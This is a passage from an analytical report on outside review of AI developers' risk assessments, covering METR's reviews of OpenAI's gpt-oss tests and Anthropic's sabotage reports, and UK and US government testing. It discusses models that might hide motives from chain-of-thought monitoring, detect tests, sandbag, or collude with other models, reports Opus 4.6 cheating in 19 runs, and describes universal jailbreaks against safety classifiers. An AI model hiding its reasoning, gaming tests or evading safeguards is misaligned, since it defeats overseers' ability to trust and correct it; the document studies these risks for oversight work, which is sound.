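Three of METR's other urgent recommendations were for clearer reporting. METR wanted to see how scores changed when the model had more computing time or more attempts, how many failures were due to refusal and how many to inability, and what OpenAI assumed about the attacker's money, skills and data. METR considers all three implemented. The sixth urgent recommendation was for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, and OpenAI implemented it only in part.

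### The undisclosed thresholds

In the published paper, Wallace and colleagues leave the final determination to "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR did not consider this a clear criterion and raised the matter again. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set before the results. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

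Pre-registration stops a company from moving a threshold after seeing a model's score. It reassures an outsider only if the outsider can see the threshold, or at least a record of when the company set it. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across releases. As a compromise, it suggests sharing regular threshold updates with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations.

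The choice of threshold could have changed whether the models counted as beating the experts. On a multiple-choice test of the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, OpenAI reports that every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. None beat 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers. METR's count of three tests on which o3 beat the experts seems to use the lower figure.

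OpenAI also describes the ProtocolQA baseline inconsistently. In the model card, OpenAI calls 54% the consensus score of its experts, but Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th-percentile score. Neither document gives the score that would have led OpenAI to rate gpt-oss High.

### What METR was not asked to assess

METR is unusually clear about the limits of its work. OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether releasing the model was a good idea, or to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR could ask OpenAI to give clear reasons for its thresholds, but it was not asked whether those reasons were valid.

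OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker are public partly because METR asked for them. Wallace and colleagues describe an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. This adversary can collect specialist data but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

A capable attacker could be better funded than that, and the person who makes the model dangerous may not be an attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then releases the result. A novice could then download the improved model without paying for the retraining. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that harmless scientific training can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product, but METR understood OpenAI's threat model to exclude the start-up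 case.

Anyone can now check the stated assumptions against other published figures. OpenAI reports that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost roughly $4 million to $6 million, also a seven-figure sum. This estimate leaves out failed experiments and perhaps later training, but it suggests that the assumed attacker is limited more by expertise than by money. A group that could hire the right engineers might not fit OpenAI's description.

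### What METR could publish

Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR had to submit its account to OpenAI for review and approval. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and it discloses one material edit. Its discussion of how OpenAI responded to its request for clear criteria originally compared the published paper with the earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI regards pre-release drafts as confidential.

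The edit concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considers unfinished. The draft may have contained more specific criteria that OpenAI later removed, or it may have been vaguer than the published paper. Without the comparison, readers can't tell whether OpenAI moved towards METR's request or away from it. OpenAI approved a text that criticises it for withholding its thresholds, so it was not using publication review to remove all criticism.

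SecureBio has since published stricter principles for its own assessments. A developer may identify confidential business information for removal but may not redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also promises to say whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. These rules would probably not have prevented the removal of METR's comparison, because OpenAI cited confidentiality and the passage concerned a draft, not a test result.

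The restriction may not be permanent. Under one contract excerpt OpenAI has published, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure for most information, but not for trade secrets. If METR's agreement has a similar clause, METR might be able to describe the draft in 2027.

### The other reviewers and the rejected advice

OpenAI received 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. It explains why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations but does not say who made them. They don't match any of METR's six, so they probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

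One reviewer wanted OpenAI to give the model several attempts at every test and keep the best result. OpenAI declined because it had already done this for part of the testing and expected little benefit from doing it for the rest. Wallace and colleagues report that such methods added no more than four percentage points in the cyber tests, which gives some support to OpenAI's decision.

Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a safety signal it could not get elsewhere, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. METR reports that o3 had outscored the experts on every other original biology test. If so, without ProtocolQA, the case that such models were below High would have depended heavily on the new troubleshooting test.

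The remaining rejected recommendation came closest to the work of a red cell. It appears to have called for measuring how much an attacker could achieve by using a closed model where it cooperates and an open model where the closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions because the questions were harmless stand-ins, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks. This is a fair reason not to make the comparison with those tests. But it also means the tests could not measure one plausible way of misusing an open model, and OpenAI did not propose another test that could.

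SecureBio also ran its own biology tests on the retrained model. According to OpenAI's summary, the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open model available when SecureBio began, but was less reliable than o3 and had less depth. On SecureBio's automated tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 that could browse the web.

That finding complicated OpenAI's second argument for release, that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. Two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out before the launch, and OpenAI's tests found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so this part of the argument relied on OpenAI's own comparisons. The comparisons were strict in one respect, since OpenAI had retrained its own model for harm but not its competitors'.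 Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could reach High even if no single one adds much.

### What the adoption counts measure

According to METR, OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria. OpenAI lists the criteria among the things it clarified, while METR counts the request as only partly addressed.

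The model card gives no separate figure for METR, and its totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. The model card counts 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, while METR counts 17 of its own, six of them urgent. Subtracting METR's figures leaves SecureBio and Kang with six urgent recommendations but only five in total. OpenAI may have counted recommendations made by two reviewers only once, and called them urgent if either reviewer did.

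Even an agreed count of adopted requests would measure influence poorly, because it would give a request for an extra graph the same weight as a request for the threshold on which the release decision depends. The count also depends on how much action qualifies as adoption. METR asked for graphs in both biology and cyber and marked the request as implemented, although it credited OpenAI with graphs for only one evaluation. The published paper also contains some graphs for cyber.

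The scope rules also affect the count. Ideas that would take more than 14 business days were out of scope, so OpenAI did not have to reject them. A developer's adoption rate can rise if it narrows what reviewers may propose or if reviewers propose easy changes.

A more useful measure of the review is which results or decisions it changed. METR influenced the evidence on ProtocolQA, which mattered a great deal to the conclusion about biology. There is no public sign that any reviewer changed the decision to release gpt-oss, though that decision may have been right. Comparing the drafts from before and after the review would show the reviewers' influence more directly, but OpenAI keeps the earlier draft confidential.

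## Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR on the same risk reports

The reports in this section cover harm that a model might start on its own, which Anthropic calls sabotage, and the danger of AI systems automating research in fields such as weapons development and AI. They do not cover people misusing a model, but they are useful here because both an internal Anthropic team and METR, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, examined them.

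A sabotage argument has much the same parts as a misuse threat model, except that the AI model takes the attacker's place. A reviewer can dispute any of Anthropic's three claims: that the model probably has no dangerous goals, that it could not carry out a complicated plan, and that staff would probably notice if it tried.

### Two reviews of the pilot report

Anthropic (2025) wrote its first sabotage report as a trial, because its policy did not yet require one for Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names the internal reviewers as Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of the Alignment Stress-Testing team. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from Anthropic's side, the team had all the same information as the report's writers. It checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a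 critique.

METR saw less than that, but said it saw more than in any of its earlier evaluations. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind a past ruling on the model's autonomy. METR could also question staff in a shared Slack channel and ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, about its tests of an early version of the model. The official review began on 20 August 2025, and METR received the last version of the report on 26 October.

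Both reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they had doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. The internal team disputed some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues largely agree with the two reviews but do not endorse every concern in them, and they think more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

METR classed its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a significant one cast real doubt on a supporting claim, and a critical one would probably have changed the conclusion. An earlier version of METR's review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version has 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so Anthropic dealt with more objections than the drop in the totals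 suggests.

One significant issue was whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, would reveal a dangerous motive. Anthropic argued that it would, because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model may not need to write out a simple motive, since training might have taught it to act on one without mentioning it.

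METR applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, many of which use artificial scenarios. If Opus 4 could detect a test without saying so in its reasoning, its good behaviour there would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. That difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought that current models might conceivably manage either if the company took no precautions.

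Anthropic and METR also had a smaller disagreement about whether a model would pretend to be weak. Anthropic thought this would be self-defeating, since people give weak models fewer opportunities to do harm. METR answered that a model might gain by waiting for a better opportunity, or by misleading researchers about how fast AI was improving. Anthropic's argument works only if the model would seek opportunities soon, and the report doesn't establish that it would.

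### What METR's questions uncovered

METR discovered one thing that the internal team had not. At the start of the review, it sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions to confirm or reject. Several concerned whether training had given the model reasons to keep its chain of thought looking innocent. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out, which would make monitoring its reasoning less useful.

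Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the final text, as quoted in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, Anthropic admits to internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR" and says its work with METR sped up some changes in its practices.

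Anthropic already had a draft of the internal review around the time METR began, and its internal reviewers had access to the same information as the authors. Access alone did not expose the mistake, just as it had not exposed the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms. METR may have done better partly because it was an outsider. It could not assume that it knew how Anthropic trained its models, so it asked for a written answer and then asked what that answer was based on. But METR could not have settled the matter itself, so Anthropic's staff had to go back and investigate.

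METR had much less success in checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses to the checklist. Anthropic openly asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which was part of the argument that Opus 4 resembled those models. METR has acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer determined to game the review.

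METR compared the full and public versions and judged that the redactions were reasonable and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. Without that comparison, readers of the public version could only have guessed whether the missing passages contained bad news.

### The Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, making the redacted text available to the Stress-Testing Team and to its technical employees more broadly. METR received the unredacted report and a draft of the team's review on 11 February, and asked about more than two dozen points. It sent Anthropic its own draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March.

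METR (2026) published a review of each version of the report and recommends the first review, because it judges the report as Anthropic originally submitted it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which objections disappeared and what Anthropic had written to prompt them. OpenAI, by contrast, had made METR remove a comparison of drafts from its gpt-oss review.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the revision removed two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as a source of dangerous goals. METR pointed out that earlier stages of training could also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not clearly stated which abilities sabotage would require, ideally in a testable form. Neither change affected the overall risk rating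 of very low but not negligible, which METR accepted for both versions.

METR was less convinced by the reasoning. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests, and METR marked its view of that claim as "Uncertain". METR knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed and inferred there might be more. In its own measurements, for example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although it used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

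The other main disagreement was about what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mostly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. At first, three said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left none of the 16 believing that the model could do it. METR thought that the follow-up might have pressured them, but could not tell how much.

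The five respondents may have misread the question, but they were nearly a third of the 16 surveyed, and Anthropic apparently followed up only with people whose answers pointed towards danger. It would have been fairer for Anthropic to question the other 11 too, since some of them might have changed their minds in the opposite direction. The survey also shows that an internal team can have a great deal of access and still receive evidence biased by the company's own procedures.

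Anthropic privately gave METR information that readers of the public report did not have, and it changed some of METR's judgements. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training tasks for anything that rewarded seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of tasks but that staff had done a basic check of those, and METR downgraded its objection. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether the model could complete a hidden task without attracting attention, which meant that the true score was probably lower than the published one. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed mistakes.

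METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March does not show that Anthropic's case was strong enough at release.

### METR on automated research

METR was most critical of another document, the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. METR found the section's support for this conclusion inadequate.

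Anthropic again relied on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that Anthropic had overlooked this danger.

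METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. A count of final verdicts would show that METR agreed with Anthropic every time, but not that it accepted one conclusion for reasons Anthropic had not given.

Even a correct conclusion can cause trouble later if the evidence doesn't support it. If Anthropic reuses the same kind of survey for a much more capable model, the results may be just as reassuring even when the model is dangerous. METR therefore recommended larger surveys, better questions and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

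### Why agreement between the reviewers counts for less

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* lists among its evidence a draft internal review carried over from the sabotage review. METR had therefore seen the internal team's thinking in all three cases. When METR agrees with the internal team, its opinion may partly repeat theirs.

For illustration, suppose two reviewers each miss a particular flaw half the time. If their mistakes are unconnected, both miss it 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, both miss it 50% of the time. Between these extremes, the chance that both miss it is 0.25 + 0.25*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses, so a correlation of 0.6 gives 40%.

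Suppose that 40 of every 100 reports contain such a flaw and that neither reviewer objects to a sound report. A single reviewer approves the 60 sound reports and 20 of the flawed ones, so 25% of approved reports are flawed. If two reviewers whose errors are unrelated must both approve, 10 of the 70 approved reports are flawed, or about 14%. If the second reviewer always follows the first, the figure stays at 25%, and the second approval gives the public no additional information.

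METR uncovered the miscommunication about training and used results from its own tests, so it did not simply follow the internal team. Seeing the internal draft might even have helped, because a reviewer who knows what a colleague has covered can look elsewhere. In that case *r* would be negative, and the two reviewers would both miss the flaw less than 25% of the time. But METR does not say whether it wrote down its objections before reading the internal draft. If it did this in future and published the two lists, readers could judge how much each reviewer had contributed.

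Even if the internal team and METR never read each other's drafts, they could make the same mistake, because both relied on Anthropic's tests and on its employees' knowledge. For example, an employee might sincerely give both of them the same wrong answer.

### What each reviewer stands to lose

Anthropic pays the Stress-Testing Team's salaries, and AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. A reviewer with shares could lose money by delaying a valuable model. The team's criticism also goes to people who run the company. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate.

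The policy gives internal critics some protection. Their feedback must go to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that Anthropic regularly briefs on its risk reports, so executives cannot keep it to themselves. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These rules help an employee who has noticed a problem and is afraid to report it, but they do much less for a team that shares the company's assumptions and has missed the problem.

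*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes METR as having no financial relationship with Anthropic. This means METR doesn't have to worry about losing fees from Anthropic, but it still depends on companies for access, and an evaluator can worry about losing access even if no company threatens to withdraw it.

Before METR's official review, a few of its staff had also commented informally, as individuals, on earlier drafts of the pilot report. Early advice can improve a document, but people who have helped shape an argument may find it harder to see what is wrong with it.

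Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. In 2025 it reviewed METR's text under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing. For the Opus 4.6 report it had a general right to veto publication. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, and says that none of its major conclusions depended on the omitted information. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if no review had appeared. A veto can still make a reviewer more cautious while writing. METR wants future agreements to let the developer redact text but not veto publication.

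METR's record is fairly reassuring about its candour. It published a finding that Anthropic had failed to support one of Anthropic's own conclusions, and it disclosed the veto. There is less evidence of how METR would act if it thought a valuable model was too dangerous to release, because it has agreed with the final risk rating in each of these reviews.

### Reviewing an argument and building one

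In these reviews, Anthropic set out its evidence and arguments, and METR criticised them. METR distinguishes this from a holistic assessment, in which it would build its own case for how dangerous a model is. METR thinks outside bodies should do both kinds of work, and that their own assessments might use different threat models.

Reviewing a finished argument takes less time and makes good use of what the developer knows, but it tends to limit the reviewer to risks the developer has already considered. METR sometimes went further. For example, it noted that the Opus 4.6 report no longer treated it as essential that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. If one were, Anthropic's case against sabotage at other companies would be much weaker.

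A reviewer who built an independent case about misuse would have to list the ways an attacker could reach the model before reading the developer's list. Doing so might have brought up Anthropic's contractors. But the reviewer would also need enough access to check each route, and developers have more reason to grant access for a review of their own argument than for an open-ended search.

### The rules for outside review

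Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains detailed rules for outside review. These rules would give a reviewer more freedom than METR had in March.

| | Version 3.4 | METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chooses after consulting the Board, and the Trust must approve | Took place before the Trust had this power |
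| Access | The whole report, with redactions only for legal reasons | Unredacted report, draft internal review and private answers |
| Timing | Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days | First draft after 14 days |
| Publication | No restrictions except on confidential information | Anthropic could require redactions or veto the review |

Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous AI can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic says they should not be teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" makes this a weak requirement, because an organisation could get most of its income from these companies and still meet it.

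The rules on conflicts are stricter. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers also may not have family or romantic relationships with anyone at Anthropic, or live with anyone who works there. The policy does not list friendship or past employment at the company as conflicts. It also does not say whether selling tests to Anthropic counts as a financial interest. That could determine whether a biosecurity group such as SecureBio, which has supplied Anthropic with tests, may review the sections on biological weapons.

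The reviewer must assess the report's evidence, reasoning and redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. It may also publish concerns about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Since July, Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers as long as at least one of them sees each part. This would let biologists review the biology, but all the reviewers could miss a risk that doesn't belong to any one section. Anthropic also says only that it expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions, although METR made its most useful discovery by asking such questions.

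A full review is mandatory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version is redacted so heavily that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy.

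When a model crosses a chemical or biological weapons threshold, even CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic does not have to let outsiders examine its reasoning unless the Trust asks. The Trust has had the power to ask since April, but it may choose a private review, which would do little for public confidence.

When Anthropic introduced the new policy in February, Williams and Freund criticised the narrow conditions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that the risk reports still relied largely on self-reporting. Anthropic responded that no well-established organisations existed to do external reviews. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. The Trust's new power answers part of their criticism, but only if it is used.

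Timing also limits what a review can achieve. The chief executive has normally approved a report before Anthropic submits it to the Board and the Trust, and Anthropic sends it to outside reviewers within a week of that submission. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, so the public may already be using the models under review. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews completed before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

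The July version also reduced the guaranteed number of internal readers. Anthropic used to share the full report with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic attributes the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. The drawback is that fewer people can compare the full report with what they see in their own work.

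### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also used one of its own models as a reviewer. According to The Next Web, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and codebase for a 24-minute review of the draft August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew, or redacted too much.

Claude disclosed that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it had examined candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. Part of the section was more reassuring than the full record justified. A system for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment,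 when it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

Anthropic published these criticisms, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time. The public therefore learned of the report's weaknesses, but Anthropic left the report largely unchanged.

Claude's review also reported that senior people had argued on both sides of Anthropic's decision to raise its rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic had cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but added that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. An outside reviewer might have struggled to learn about this disagreement from interviews with volunteers.

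Claude had wide access but no independence by any of the usual tests. Anthropic trained the model, chose it as the reviewer, set the question and decided whether to publish the answer. Anthropic could have run the review several times and published the version it preferred, although there is no sign that it did. The review's criticisms are worth taking seriously because Anthropic had little reason to invent them and accepted them as fair, but its praise is much weaker evidence. If Claude models share a tendency that their training has hidden, a Claude reviewer may overlook it or fail to report it.

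METR had warned about a similar problem in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. It recommended that Anthropic use several AI models for important checks, ideally with people verifying the results, in case one model missed something or colluded with the model under review. A rival company's model would be a more independent reviewer than Claude, but Anthropic would have to show it the same internal messages and code.

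## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

A developer doesn't choose or pay a government testing institute, but it can refuse to give the institute access to a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test it first, which broke no British law. Three months earlier, the US government had used a much harsher power when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two other models.

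### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced UK AISI in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The idea came from a meeting he held that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. So the leaders of companies that the institute now tests helped convince Sunak that the matter was urgent.

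UK AISI has about 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million of government money. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year. The British figure doesn't appear to be annual, but even spread over ten years, it would provide nearly five times CAISI's current budget each year.

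CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. When it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST said the institute would work closely with its British partner to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. UK AISI is also part of the government. The science department used to run it, and by September 2026 the Cabinet Office was answering press questions about its work.

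### Access by agreement and access by law

Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In October the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By August 2026 the government's position had softened a little. Narayan still defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

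The European Commission has had stronger powers under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the provider's programming interface or by deeper technical means, including access to source code. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

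These powers apply to models already on the European market, so they don't guarantee a test before release. They may not cover Mythos 5.1 at all, because only selected US organisations can use it. But *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could perhaps examine much of the same system through it.

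### What the companies reported in September 2025

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the two institutes. Both companies wanted to stay on good terms with the institutes, and they chose which findings to report. The institutes did not dispute the accounts, and NIST said CAISI's research had led to concrete security improvements at both companies.

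Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes unusually deep access. Both institutes received early versions of the classifiers and could use models with safeguards ranging from none to the full set. They also saw the safeguards' design, a list of known vulnerabilities, the detailed rules on what the classifiers should block, and the classifiers' scores in real time.

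OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar package that the company gave UK AISI for testing the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It included the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off account bans so that the testers could keep working. CAISI worked with OpenAI that summer on a different problem, the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf.

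| Tester and developer | Access | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes, Anthropic | Successive versions of the classifiers, before and after release | Several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards |
| UK AISI, OpenAI | Safeguard prototypes, models without safeguards, the monitors' reasoning | More than a dozen vulnerability reports, and further training for the classifiers |
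| UK AISI, OpenAI | The whole product, tested from end to end | Changes to settings that had let harmful content avoid moderation |
| CAISI, OpenAI | An early look at ChatGPT Agent, then the released product | Two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day |

Time seems to have mattered as much as depth. Anthropic says sustained work finds more complex vulnerabilities than a single evaluation would. UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round so that the institute could attack them again. CAISI at first thought the two flaws it found were useless to an attacker, but further analysis turned up a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. An evaluator with only a week, about as long as outsiders had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, might well have stopped before finding it.

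CAISI's discovery was serious, because an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. But the user would have been the victim of that attack, and a misuse threat model deals with users who are themselves the attackers, so the finding is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's misuse assumptions were right.

UK AISI's work on biology is more relevant to misuse threat models. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the company's safeguards substantially stronger by the end of that work. A universal attack on the full moderation system now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably get a real attacker banned before the attack was ready.

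That conclusion depends on how OpenAI acts on flags as well as on the classifiers. Suppose each flag has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, and OpenAI can link all of an attacker's flags to the same person. An attacker who sets off 100 flags would then have about a 13% chance of avoiding a ban. If the chance per flag were 0.2%, that would rise to about 82%. UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so its results show how many flags an attack produces but not how OpenAI responds to them.

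### What the institutes have measured

UK AISI publishes much more than CAISI about its own tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers more than 30 systems over two years. On open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates scored 38%, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than that, or about 61%. The institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, the effort experts needed to get past the safeguards differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

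The institute also ran a study in which non-experts had to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. AISI gives a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the 95% level. It scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. To check that the scores were meaningful, it then had some of the AI-generated protocols carried out in a laboratory.

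Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes 4.7 times the odds of success as "almost five times more likely", which would be right only if success were very rare. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54% with AI, or 2.7 times as many people. If 5% had succeeded, the rate with AI would be about 20%, or four times as many. Both effects would be large, but they would give a developer quite different estimates of how many more people could attempt an attack.

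In 2026 most of the institute's published numbers concerned cyberattacks. It uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Shah (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The same version also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

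UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its previous estimate of eight months. These figures come from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens, although the institute has used up to 100 million in other experiments and expects the newest models to gain most from a larger budget. Anthropic's outside critics raised a similar problem in September with the budget for the company's RNA test. UK AISI disclosed the limit and has since published work showing that higher limits change the measured capability.

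The institute also compares open models with closed ones. In summer 2026 AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Once an open model matches a closed one, attackers can use it to avoid the closed model's safeguards. A developer that expects its safeguards to hold attackers back for a year may therefore be overestimating by several months, even if nobody breaks them. AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model, and found it behind the leading American closed models on cyber capability.

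### How far they have challenged misuse assumptions

Most of this work measures two parts of a misuse threat model: how much the model helps an attacker and how well the safeguards hold up. A developer can use these measurements without anyone asking whether its threat model assumes the right attacker.

UK AISI's end-to-end testing of OpenAI's products is the clearest documented challenge to an assumption. Any argument that relies on moderation assumes that harmful content reaches the moderation system, and UK AISI found settings under which it did not. This is the same kind of fault as the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms, although OpenAI doesn't say how much real traffic was affected.

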